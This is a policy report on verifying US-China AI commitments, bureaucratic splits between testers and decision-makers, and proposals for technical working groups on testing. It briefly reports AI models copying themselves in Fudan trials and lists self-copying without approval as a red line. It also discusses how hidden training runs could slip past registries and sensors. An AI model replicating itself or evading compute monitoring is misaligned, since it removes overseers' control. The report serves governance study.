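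The registry comes first, and it would have to be very accurate because the run needs only 0.64% of the country's chips. Even a registry that was 99% complete would miss 50,000 chips, more than the run needs. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, which would make them harder to use together, but inspectors could not assume so. Satellites and power records would help inspectors look for a large unlisted site, but its power draw of 26 to 45 megawatts would be much like that of many ordinary industrial sites.

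Fingerprints of the kind Shavit proposed would make it easy to check registered chips. If a developer secretly trained a model of twice the permitted size on 32,000 H100s over 180 days, any fingerprint from the second half of the run would prove that it had passed the threshold. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, nearly all 32,000 would hold proof, and a random sample of about 360 registered chips would include at least one of them 90% of the time. One inspector could check that many chips twice a year. But chips do not keep these fingerprints today, and if inspectors sampled only after the run had ended, they would find out about a model that already existed.

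Taps, recomputation and power sensors could replace the fingerprints in large declared data centres, but their precision would then matter. If inspectors can estimate the computing done by 100,000 H100s only to within 10%, the work of 10,000 chips could go unexplained. Those chips could perform about 3×10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is well below the threshold, but about 1.3×10²⁶ in a year, which is above it. Random errors would mostly cancel out over a year, but errors from a sensor that always read low would add up.

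Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would cover what the instruments missed, including unlisted sites. If the two governments combined these human sources with a partial registry, satellites and site visits, using the tools available in December 2026, they would have a fair chance of noticing a new site built for an undeclared run. They would probably miss such a run inside a large data centre that also served ordinary customers, unless someone told them.

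Some things would remain unseen even with every instrument in place:

- training runs below the threshold, including distillation and much of the reinforcement learning that improves a finished model
- chips that the owner had exempted from monitoring, such as those at military sites
- copies of a model after training, and what people did with them
- better algorithms

Exemptions could be the largest of these gaps. Shavit acknowledged that chips are also used for climate modelling and other scientific work, and that some would have to run without the fingerprints until inspectors can reliably tell such work from AI training. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips that an owner had let them monitor.

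The rule could still be worth having, because it would work with weaker verification than a cap would need. A government that hides a training run from this agreement gains only secrecy, since it could have trained the same model openly. Because the government has less to gain from cheating, a fairly low probability of detection (d) would be enough to deter it.

### Which commitments could be checked

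Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that an agreement has to cover secret military and intelligence uses. Under these assumptions, governments could already verify promises to pool resources. They could also verify promises to share chips or knowledge of risks, if the sender accepted that the recipient might misuse them. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the five years. For a joint system to detect and respond to emergencies in computing, the answer would change from "no" to "maybe" over the same period.

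The table applies their findings, and those of the other studies, to commitments that the United States and China might plausibly discuss.

| Commitment | Main check | What the check would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Checkable now** | | |
| Meet by a set date | Attendance | Whether anyone said anything useful |
| Share findings about a danger | The recipient repeats the tests | Findings that the sender withheld |
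| Contribute money or chips to a joint project | Shared accounts and site visits | Resources kept for national projects |
| Announce very large new data centres | Satellites, power records and visits | What the sites compute, and smaller sites |
| **Checkable after some years of engineering** | | |
| Declare large training runs | Registry, taps, sensors and recomputation | Exempt chips and unlisted sites |
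| Use a certain cluster only to run models | Taps and recomputation | Training elsewhere |
| Widely deploy only models that pass agreed tests | Tests in a neutral data centre | Small-scale use, and dangers outside the tests |
| **No known check** | | |
| Delete a model and keep no copies | None | Any copy on a private drive |
| Limit research into better algorithms | Human sources only | Most of the work |
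| Limit how AI weapons behave in use | Very little | Software changes after an inspection |
| Keep launch decisions for nuclear weapons with people | None that either military would accept | The command system itself |

The last commitment is the one both governments published after Lima in 2024. No leader gains much by breaking it and letting a machine decide on nuclear war, which may be why the governments could make it without a way to verify it. For AI weapons in general, Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years, because the devices move around, what they do is secret, and armed forces will not let a rival inspect them.

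The five years of serious work needed to develop these methods had hardly begun by late 2026. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for devices that would attach to chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware after an announcement in 2025. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other researchers, divides the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

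The delay matters because better algorithms keep reducing the size of the runs that inspectors have to find. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, a run that takes 10²⁷ operations today would in five years need only about 530 B200s for 90 days, far fewer than the thousands of chips that the RAND paper's methods cover. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced models at any given time, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

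## Technical knowledge and political authority sit in different agencies

Inspectors' findings are of little use to a government unless its officials can understand them and have the power to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, argues that neither country has a single agency with the ability to test models, authority over national security, responsibility for industrial policy, a role in diplomacy and access to the top leader. The people who can test a model are usually not the ones who can decide what happens to it, a problem the analysis calls an expertise-authority gap.

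An agreement to test whether new models can help people make biological weapons would need five kinds of people. Specialists would have to write questions that expose a dangerous model. Security officials would have to decide which questions a rival could see, because a good set of questions is partly a guide to making the weapon. Economic officials would work out what the tests cost companies, and diplomats would negotiate the text. Someone would also have to win Trump's or Xi's approval and keep that approval once companies complained. A delegation without the specialists could agree that testing is important but couldn't decide which tests to run.

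The analysts still consider mistrust fundamental, but they argue that divided bureaucracies help explain why so little follows even when leaders want to cooperate, and why a summit then produces "a channel rather than a process".

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The main example is the first official U.S.-China meeting on AI, in Geneva. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names the two officials who led the American side, both of whom specialised in technology. Tarun Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce.

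Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. According to the ministry's readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, he brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Choosing Yang made sense if the aim was to steady relations with Washington. Geopolitechs' later article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with the United States, which were partly about the climate and partly a way to keep the two governments cooperating. But the Americans had come to discuss security and how to govern AI. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that they wanted a detailed conversation about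 the most extreme risks, while the Chinese officials wanted Washington to lift export controls.

So each side raised a subject that the heads of the other delegation were poorly placed to settle. Yang was responsible for relations with America, not for testing models. Chhabra and Center had come to talk about safety, and a decision to ease chip controls would have had to come from well above them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. The two governments reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed at Woodside, but neither readout mentions a shared task or a date for meeting again.

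Later accounts disagree about how much expertise the delegations had. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, says the United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign policy officials. The Asia Society analysts say both sides relied on generalists. They may define "expert" differently, since someone can know technology policy well without having tested a model. The White House listed departments rather than offices, so its statement doesn't show whether the Commerce officials tested AI models, enforced export controls or did neither. The Chinese delegation was also more varied than the usual story suggests, because it included the industry ministry and the internet regulator, which write many of China's AI rules. All three accounts come from outside analysts, and the mismatch is much clearer for the heads of the delegations than for the other members.

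The Asia Society analysts also blame staffing for the channel's collapse after Trump took office. NSC staff usually leave with the president they serve, and the State Department envoy's post also ended in the transition. The government's model testers kept working under a new name. If the two governments had agreed in Geneva on a joint task for these testers and their Chinese colleagues, someone in Washington would still have had a reason to write to Beijing in February 2025.

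But this can only be part of the explanation. The two sides didn't meet again in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, while Biden was still in office. Geopolitechs adds that the new administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks and concentrated on chips. Better staffing might have left someone inside the government to defend the talks, but it would not have made the president want them.

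The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, issued six months after Geneva, shows that governments can reach some agreements without model testers. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already thought it wise to keep people in charge of launch decisions, so officials only had to negotiate when and how to say so. A shared threshold for dangerous models would require testers, because someone has to measure whether a model has reached it.

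### Who does what in Washington

The table sorts the main bodies in each country by the five functions. Several could appear in more than one row.

| Function | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes |
| National security | National Security Agency (NSA); National Cyber Director | Ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
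| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry ministry; state planning commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury, through the trade talks | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry, through the trade talks |
| Access to the top | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Asia Society analysts say it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements, but it can't license a model or stop a release.

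In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the administration implemented a new executive order. Published evaluations matter for diplomacy because they let Chinese specialists study American methods without anyone having to approve a meeting. Carrying out Bessent's November offer to exchange best practices for testing would also depend heavily on CAISI's work.

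Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under it, security agencies run a classified test of how well a model can hack, with CAISI's help. A model that passes a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office helped draft the order, has sought the lead on frontier models, but his office coordinates network defence and does not specialise in evaluating AI.

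The NSA has much deeper technical skills, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral adviser on cyber safety. The secrecy of the test is another obstacle. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told Quartz (2026) that he expected the first meeting to work on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The American officials there would have a definition but could not disclose its threshold.

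The Energy Department comes closer to combining expertise with security authority. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. These were the government's only regular classified tests of frontier models before the June order. The Asia Society analysts think weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early subject for technical talks, since neither government wants that knowledge to spread. They consider hacking much more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Yet the June order concentrates on hacking, so the United States is building most of its new testing system around a subject it will find hard to discuss with China.

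Commerce employs both the leading testers and officials with power over model releases, but they work in separate offices. Its export control officials used that power in June, when they made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5.

The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be the natural choice to handle talks on military AI. It is a less obvious choice for talks on commercial models, because a rule that delays a new model, unlike a limit on missiles, affects thousands of businesses that rely on the product.

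### Who does what in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires developers of large language models to pass security assessments and register their services, a legal check that the United States lacks. The agency built this system largely to control information, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department.

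In September 2025 a national standards committee working under the regulator's guidance issued the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers hacking, loss of human control, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and includes a system for grading risks. The Asia Society analysts consider it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier dangers. American and Chinese testers could use it to choose a first topic, but no Chinese agency is clearly responsible for testing the strongest models against it.

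Other ministries handle parts of AI policy. The industry ministry sets technical standards, and the planning commission directs investment in data centres. The commerce ministry runs export controls and trade talks, though the planning commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University, to assess particular risks. The security ministries know a great deal about hacking, and the armed forces follow AI through their own channel.

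The analysts write that Xi has also divided responsibility at the top, giving several senior leaders overlapping portfolios rather than putting one in charge of AI. His chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits above the internet regulator. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy and economic planning, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. He Lifeng, the vice premier who negotiates with Bessent, handles finance and trade and has allies in the planning commission. This makes it harder for any one of them to build a rival centre of power, but a disagreement between, say, the regulator and the industry ministry may have to go up to Xi.

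### A network facing an agency

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has no testing staff of its own, although it looks like CAISI's natural partner and China presented it in much that role around the Paris summit of February 2025. It is a network of existing institutes whose members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an institute at Tsinghua and think tanks linked to the industry ministry.

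If CAISI wanted this network to repeat a test that had produced a worrying result, it would have to choose which member to ask. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious choice because it has published its own framework for managing frontier risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his company's. But the laboratory also trains models, so CAISI might be giving useful information to a competitor. The Beijing Academy would be a politically awkward partner because it is on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

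Even if the test went well, the member could not promise that a Chinese ministry would act on the result. CAISI can't promise much either, but as a government office it can receive classified information and pass a warning up through the Commerce Department. The analysts found no sign that Chinese testing institutes have similar links with security agencies for testing models under classified conditions.

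The Chinese network also has advantages. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and has signed joint statements with Western scientists through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He and his colleagues may know their foreign counterparts better than many officials do. The Asia Society analysts hope that talks with Washington will push Beijing to give a few member institutes clear authority to test. They also fault the American side, including CAISI, for not engaging seriously with China's safety researchers at international meetings. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, they left China out.

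### Running the dialogue through trade officials

The officials handling AI in the 2026 dialogue have excellent access to their leaders but little background in testing. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York in September. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, reports that they discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue along with the Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts. According to Stanciuc, working-level teams continued the talks into Monday. Those teams may have included specialists whom neither government named.

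Bessent can take a proposal straight to Trump, which Chhabra and Center presumably could not do. He also has a long-standing interest in AI, and his department already worries about AI-driven attacks on banks. But his staff is small, and Treasury has rarely played a large part in AI policy, so he has to borrow people who can evaluate an AI model.

Many of those people work for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose views on chip restrictions differ from Bessent's. Bessent had spoken publicly about those differences, but on 20 November he played them down, telling CNBC that everyone was following Trump's instructions, Reuters reported. The disagreement need not stop CAISI from helping. Treasury helped write the November chip rule, which suggests that Bessent can prevail on matters Commerce controls when he cares enough. But an arrangement that depends on Bessent's standing with Trump could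 end when Bessent leaves.

He Lifeng has a similar problem. He can offer farm purchases or tariff cuts within his portfolio, but the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the science ministry answer to other leaders. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is in charge of the dialogue. The commerce ministry promised to follow up on the New York session through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times, but the foreign ministry had announced the dialogue in May and was still answering questions about it in late September.

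The weakness is most obvious in military matters. Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither he nor China's commerce ministry has authority over the armed forces. The Pentagon and the Chinese military would have to write new orders to change how their forces use AI, and nobody has publicly assigned them that work.

### Cause or symptom

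A sceptic could say that the split between agencies is a result of leaders' weak interest in an agreement, rather than the reason diplomacy has been hard to sustain. Leaders who badly want an agreement can appoint a negotiator, move experts between departments and order ministries to cooperate. If Trump and Xi have not done so, perhaps they don't want an agreement very much.

Good evidence supports this view. Geopolitechs records that after the Beijing summit in May, Trump told Fox News it was "a little hard" to add guardrails while the two countries were competing, but that he wanted some. In September he was still reluctant to add new ones, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. His administration can also move quickly, since it issued the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted Fable 5 three days after its release.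 The weak capacity is partly its own doing, because the White House removed CAISI's head and the administration paused its reports.

But these decisions don't show that Trump wanted the talks to fail. Burns lost his job because of his ties to Anthropic, and Xi's division of the AI portfolio fits his habit of balancing his subordinates, which has little to do with Washington. Leaders can want talks and still damage the bodies needed to conduct them when another priority matters more at the time.

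China's preparations give the bureaucratic explanation some support. One contributor to DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, argues that Beijing has a real incentive to agree on rules against misuse because it fears American hacking tools that it can't obtain itself. In July, a Reuters source cited by Quartz said that Beijing wanted technical rather than political talks, but would need about a month of internal consultations to decide which ministries should send people. Bessent had said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place after four months, with trade officials as its public face. The delay may also have been intended to bring the session close to Xi's visit.

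Trump and Xi agreed in principle to the Board of Trade at the same May summit, and by 20 September Greer was calling it operational. By then the AI dialogue had held one session and still had no public staff or agenda. The leaders may have cared more about tariffs, but the trade negotiators also started with a large advantage because they already knew the subject, had authority to bargain over it and had met many times.

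Weak technical capacity could account for much of the delay on definitions and tests, since a government without good testers might need months to define a serious AI incident. But by mid-November neither government had publicly named an official to receive the alert or announced the date of a meeting, and those tasks need no technical skill. Low priority is the more likely reason for these delays, though secrecy may explain some of them.

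The two causes also reinforce each other. Leaders have little reason to spend effort on talks if they hear that the result will be just another vague statement, and agencies that expect their leader to lose interest may not assign good people. MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send senior officials together with real experts, which would at least show whether a lack of expertise was the problem. The Asia Society analysts suggest watching whether the Chinese team includes Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher who heads an institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CAISI's director would be the obvious American counterpart. If both attended with their leaders' backing and the talks still produced nothing specific, it would be much harder to blame the bureaucracy.

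## The proposal to begin with technical working groups

If the people who understand frontier AI are not the people who can make decisions about it, one option is to let the specialists start work before the leaders have agreed on much. A technical working group is a standing body of specialists from each government, below the level of ministers, who meet regularly on a narrow task. In an arms negotiation, leaders usually choose a limit and then ask technicians to make it work. Supporters of working groups would reverse that order. They expect that specialists who compare tests for a few years will give their leaders a better idea of which promises are worth making.

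### What its supporters want

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from the main American and Chinese agencies to meet often and exchange research and plans for judging and reducing the risks of AI models. The two sides would not trade concessions. Their short list of dangers covers hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models. They reject the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, that the talks should aim for agreements constraining AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, in the United States. They think limits on releasing models might come up eventually, after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

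Sheehan (2026) proposes a still more modest version in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI because it thinks this serves its own security, whatever the other does. Meetings would help each side improve its tests and see what the other is doing, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials come only to trade safety promises for chips.

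Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often makes it clear whether the other side has put serious work into a problem, though he doesn't expect American officials to take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for some danger. He hopes to build confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions. This is more realistic than hoping for friendship, but it isn't trust in Kydd's sense, because a government can understand a danger very well and still decide to race.

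*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both, then work out good ways to test for and guard against them. They would discuss how to test for a danger but not the results. The proposal also calls for experts from outside government to take part, including members of China's CnAISDA network, and for Britain's AI Security Institute to keep conversations going when relations are bad.

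Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After scientists around the world condemned him, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer point out that China's rules now resemble Western ones, at least on paper. This happened without a treaty, but neither government expected edited babies to give it a strategic advantage, so China lost little by changing its rules.

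Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare how the two countries evaluate models, classify risks and decide on releases. She suggests holding some exchanges online or in third countries, so that researchers need not worry that attending will make it harder to travel later. But she considers the obstacles more political than technical, and thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence to make much progress. If she is right, a working group meant to build confidence would need some already in place.

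Other Chinese scholars attach conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of their views by the newsletter aisafetychina, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks defined by the United States alone. Cai wants both sides to share test methods and incident reports, which would be awkward for an American delegation that expected mainly to teach.

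The Asia Society analysts expect a process lasting at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare tests, security and diplomatic officials would oversee that work, and the governments would add narrow confidence-building measures on dangers they already recognise. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, proposes a similar structure, with a coordinating group of appointed representatives above subgroups of technical officials and industry specialists. These two designs deal most directly with the split between expertise and authority, because they give testers a regular way to reach someone who can act.

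### How meetings are supposed to lead to commitments

Supporters rarely set out every step between a first meeting and a promise by two presidents. The most ambitious version of the argument has six steps. Suppose, for example, that a working group is studying whether AI models help people make biological weapons.

The proposal begins with a common vocabulary. Chinese regulators have long focused on political content, so a Chinese official who calls a model unsafe may mean something quite different from what an American means by the same word. Once the specialists agree on what counts as dangerous help, and to whom, they can build tests that give similar results on the same model in either country.

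Working on the tests together creates some personal trust. After a few meetings, an American tester knows which Chinese colleagues do careful work and admit mistakes, and can ask them about an odd result. With comparable tests and colleagues they trust, the specialists can reach a shared estimate of the risk. Each team then advises its own leaders, who are more likely to believe a warning from their own staff than one from a rival. Finally, the leaders make commitments, which might include both requiring developers to run the test before releasing a model.

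Political scientists have studied parts of this process. Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" in a 1992 article for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to judge evidence and what policy should achieve. He argued that uncertain leaders turn to such experts, and that experts who agree across borders can move several governments in the same direction. Haas had earlier studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria at first suspected that pollution rules were a way to hold back its industry, but came to support them as marine scientists gained influence inside its government. Many Chinese analysts now have a similar suspicion about AI safety rules. Emanuel Adler made a similar argument to Haas's about the Cold War, tracing the idea of nuclear arms control from a small circle of American strategists into the Kennedy administration and then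 to Moscow.

Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) describes networks of regulators, such as bank supervisors, who exchange information, help each other enforce rules and gradually bring those rules closer together, often without a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander hope that talks on AI could grow into something similar. A bank supervisor who learns of a better rule abroad can often apply it at home, but CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have no such power. Slaughter's theory therefore fits AI testers poorly until their governments give them more power.

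Haas's theory also has a demanding condition, that the scientists had to gain influence in their own countries before policy changed. The steps from a shared estimate to advice and then to commitments therefore look weaker than the earlier ones. Even if each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the sequence would succeed only about 26% of the time.

That figure matters less for Sheehan's version, which can work without the whole sequence. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to test models for dangerous biological capabilities and withheld one unsafe model as a result, Americans would be safer even if the two presidents never signed an agreement.

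### A first year of work on biological misuse

The table sketches a possible first year for a group on biological weapons, with a meeting every quarter. It follows the limits on sharing that Knight and Singer propose.

| Quarter | Task | What each side shares | What each side withholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Agree on terms | Definitions of a novice, of dangerous help and of a refusal | Classified thresholds and lists of the pathogens it fears most |
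| Second | Design a laboratory study | Group sizes, safety rules, scoring and harmless substitute tasks | Dangerous procedures, and prompts that draw the most help from a model |
| Third | Test the same open-weight model separately | Scores on the harmless tasks, and the settings used | Detailed results on dangerous tasks, and access to closed models |
| Fourth | Compare safeguards and report to leaders | General designs for filters and limits on use | Known ways around them, and anything about a model's inner workings |

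The second-quarter study would be what Knight and Singer call a wet-lab proxy study. Volunteers with different levels of training attempt a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a dangerous agent. Some use an AI model, others use only published literature, and the researchers compare how many in each group succeed.

Such studies are expensive, which gives both countries a practical reason to coordinate. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the literature alone and a model raises this to 25%. A laboratory would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 50 in each, it would miss the effect about half the time. An American and a Chinese laboratory with 50 people in each group could combine their results, but only if they had used the same model, task and scoring.

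Testing an open-weight model avoids several of the disputes of 2026. Both sides can download it, so no Chinese team needs an account with an American company, and nobody has to decide whether the team's thousands of questions are research or distillation. But neither side learns anything about the other's closed models, which may be the most dangerous.

A harder problem is that a model's score depends on how skilfully the testers question it, and both sides would keep their methods to themselves. If the American team found that a model completed 40% of the tasks and the Chinese team found 20%, the gap might come from better American prompts or from a mistake by either team. The group could check for mistakes by having both teams use identical prompts on the harmless tasks. Each team could then test the dangerous tasks privately with its own methods and tell the other only whether the model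 had crossed an agreed level.

Singer wants the American government to work closely with AI companies on the agenda, because the companies are best placed to notice when answering a question would reveal something valuable. He adds that officials should keep the companies' interests in mind. A developer might say a test should stay secret because the test is dangerous, or because the developer's model does badly on it.

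The same agenda would be harder to follow for hacking, because a realistic test can include usable methods for breaking into software and the American threshold for a dangerous model is classified. A cyber group might have to spend most of its first year on definitions and on how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

### Whether shared tests help a rival

One objection is that safety research can make a rival's AI stronger. The RAND commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has also inspired more efficient designs. And governments may take more risks with safer systems, for example by putting a somewhat more reliable but still flawed model into a weapon.

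Sheehan suggests comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have it. But these effects are hard to predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, began largely as safety research but also made models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its predecessor GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. A committee deciding in 2019 whether to share the method could easily have misjudged whether it met Sheehan's test.

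The risk of cooperation varies a great deal by subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways that cooperation could backfire: it could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner an opening for sabotage. The paper applies these to four areas of research and concludes that rivals could more easily work together on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations and shared infrastructure.

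Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard procedure for managing risks, mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that one country steers the standard to suit its own companies. Verification research is mostly about how to confirm claims about a system, such as how much compute a training run used, and rarely makes models better. It could still reveal details of a country's chips. A partner could also plant a hidden flaw in the verification tools that would let it fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

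Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, can be used for almost anything, including work that neither side would want the other to do. Evaluations are risky to share mainly because of the skilful questioning described above, since a prompt that gets the best performance from a model in a test will often do the same in ordinary use. A good test also helps a developer who wants a dangerous ability to measure progress towards it. Rivals can avoid most of these problems by testing for harmless faults, such as biased or false answers, but those are not the dangers that led Washington and Beijing to start talking.

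Most supporters of working groups want to begin with testing, which Bucknall and colleagues place among the harder areas. Singer co-wrote both the paper and two of the proposals. His rule of sharing how to run a test but not its contents reduces the conflict between them, because an agreed way of running a study is closer to a protocol than to an evaluation. RAND would go further and avoid technical matters where possible. Its commentary suggests discussing frameworks for managing risk, how dangerous a model must be to deserve extra concern, and what China has learned from its incident-reporting rules.

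RAND's commentary also responds to the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, arguing that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress accelerates. The American lead has since shrunk. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. China therefore now has less to gain from an American test. But AI now speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, so each month of lead may be worth more.

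On balance, the objection is a good reason to withhold prompts, question sets and anything about a model's internals, but not to refuse to discuss definitions, study sizes or laboratory safety rules, much of which scientists already publish.

### What exchanges on AI have produced

The United States and China have not publicly set up an official technical group on AI, so the evidence comes from unofficial talks and from testing among friendly governments.

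The International Dialogues on AI Safety had held five meetings by early 2026, according to Yaqi Li's student prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Participants at a later meeting in Venice recommended research on verification.

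The scientists in Beijing had agreed that AI systems copying themselves was a danger, but they had not agreed on a test for it. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, one American and one Chinese, had copied themselves in at least half of their trials. By the plain wording of the statement, developers had already crossed a red line. But the researchers had given the models tools and told them to make the copies, which is much less alarming than a model escaping on its own initiative. Without an agreed test, nobody could say with authority whether the result counted.

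The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a conference in April 2025, sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Its 88 signatories came from 11 countries, which shows that scientists from rival countries can largely agree on what they don't know. Because it recommends more research rather than limits, a government could welcome it without changing any policy.

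The longest-running exchange is the Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019. China Focus counts twelve rounds, held through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024, nearly five years after the dialogue began, and updated it in January 2026.

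In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, two American participants describe the talks. R. David Edelman says they rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that governments can disown anything the participants suggest. Officials also can seldom spend a hundred hours on one subject. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, says meetings can seem to achieve nothing before things suddenly improve. He may well be right, but this makes the talks hard to judge, because fruitless meetings look the same whether or not a breakthrough is coming.

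The strongest claim for the influence of the unofficial talks comes from MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), who say in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the talks helped lay the groundwork for the official Geneva meeting of May 2024. Yet Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. Five years of unofficial talks may have helped persuade the two governments to meet, but the officials still arrived with different agendas. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, though both governments had other reasons to make it.

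Li thinks the weak point is getting results to policymakers. There is no procedure for sending the glossary's definitions to the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The Americans who attend unofficial talks and those who brief Congress on AI also work in largely separate circles. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes some Western colleagues wonder whether they are hearing a scholar's view or an official one. Li suggests appointing liaisons to the standards bodies in both countries and hiring more participants into government.

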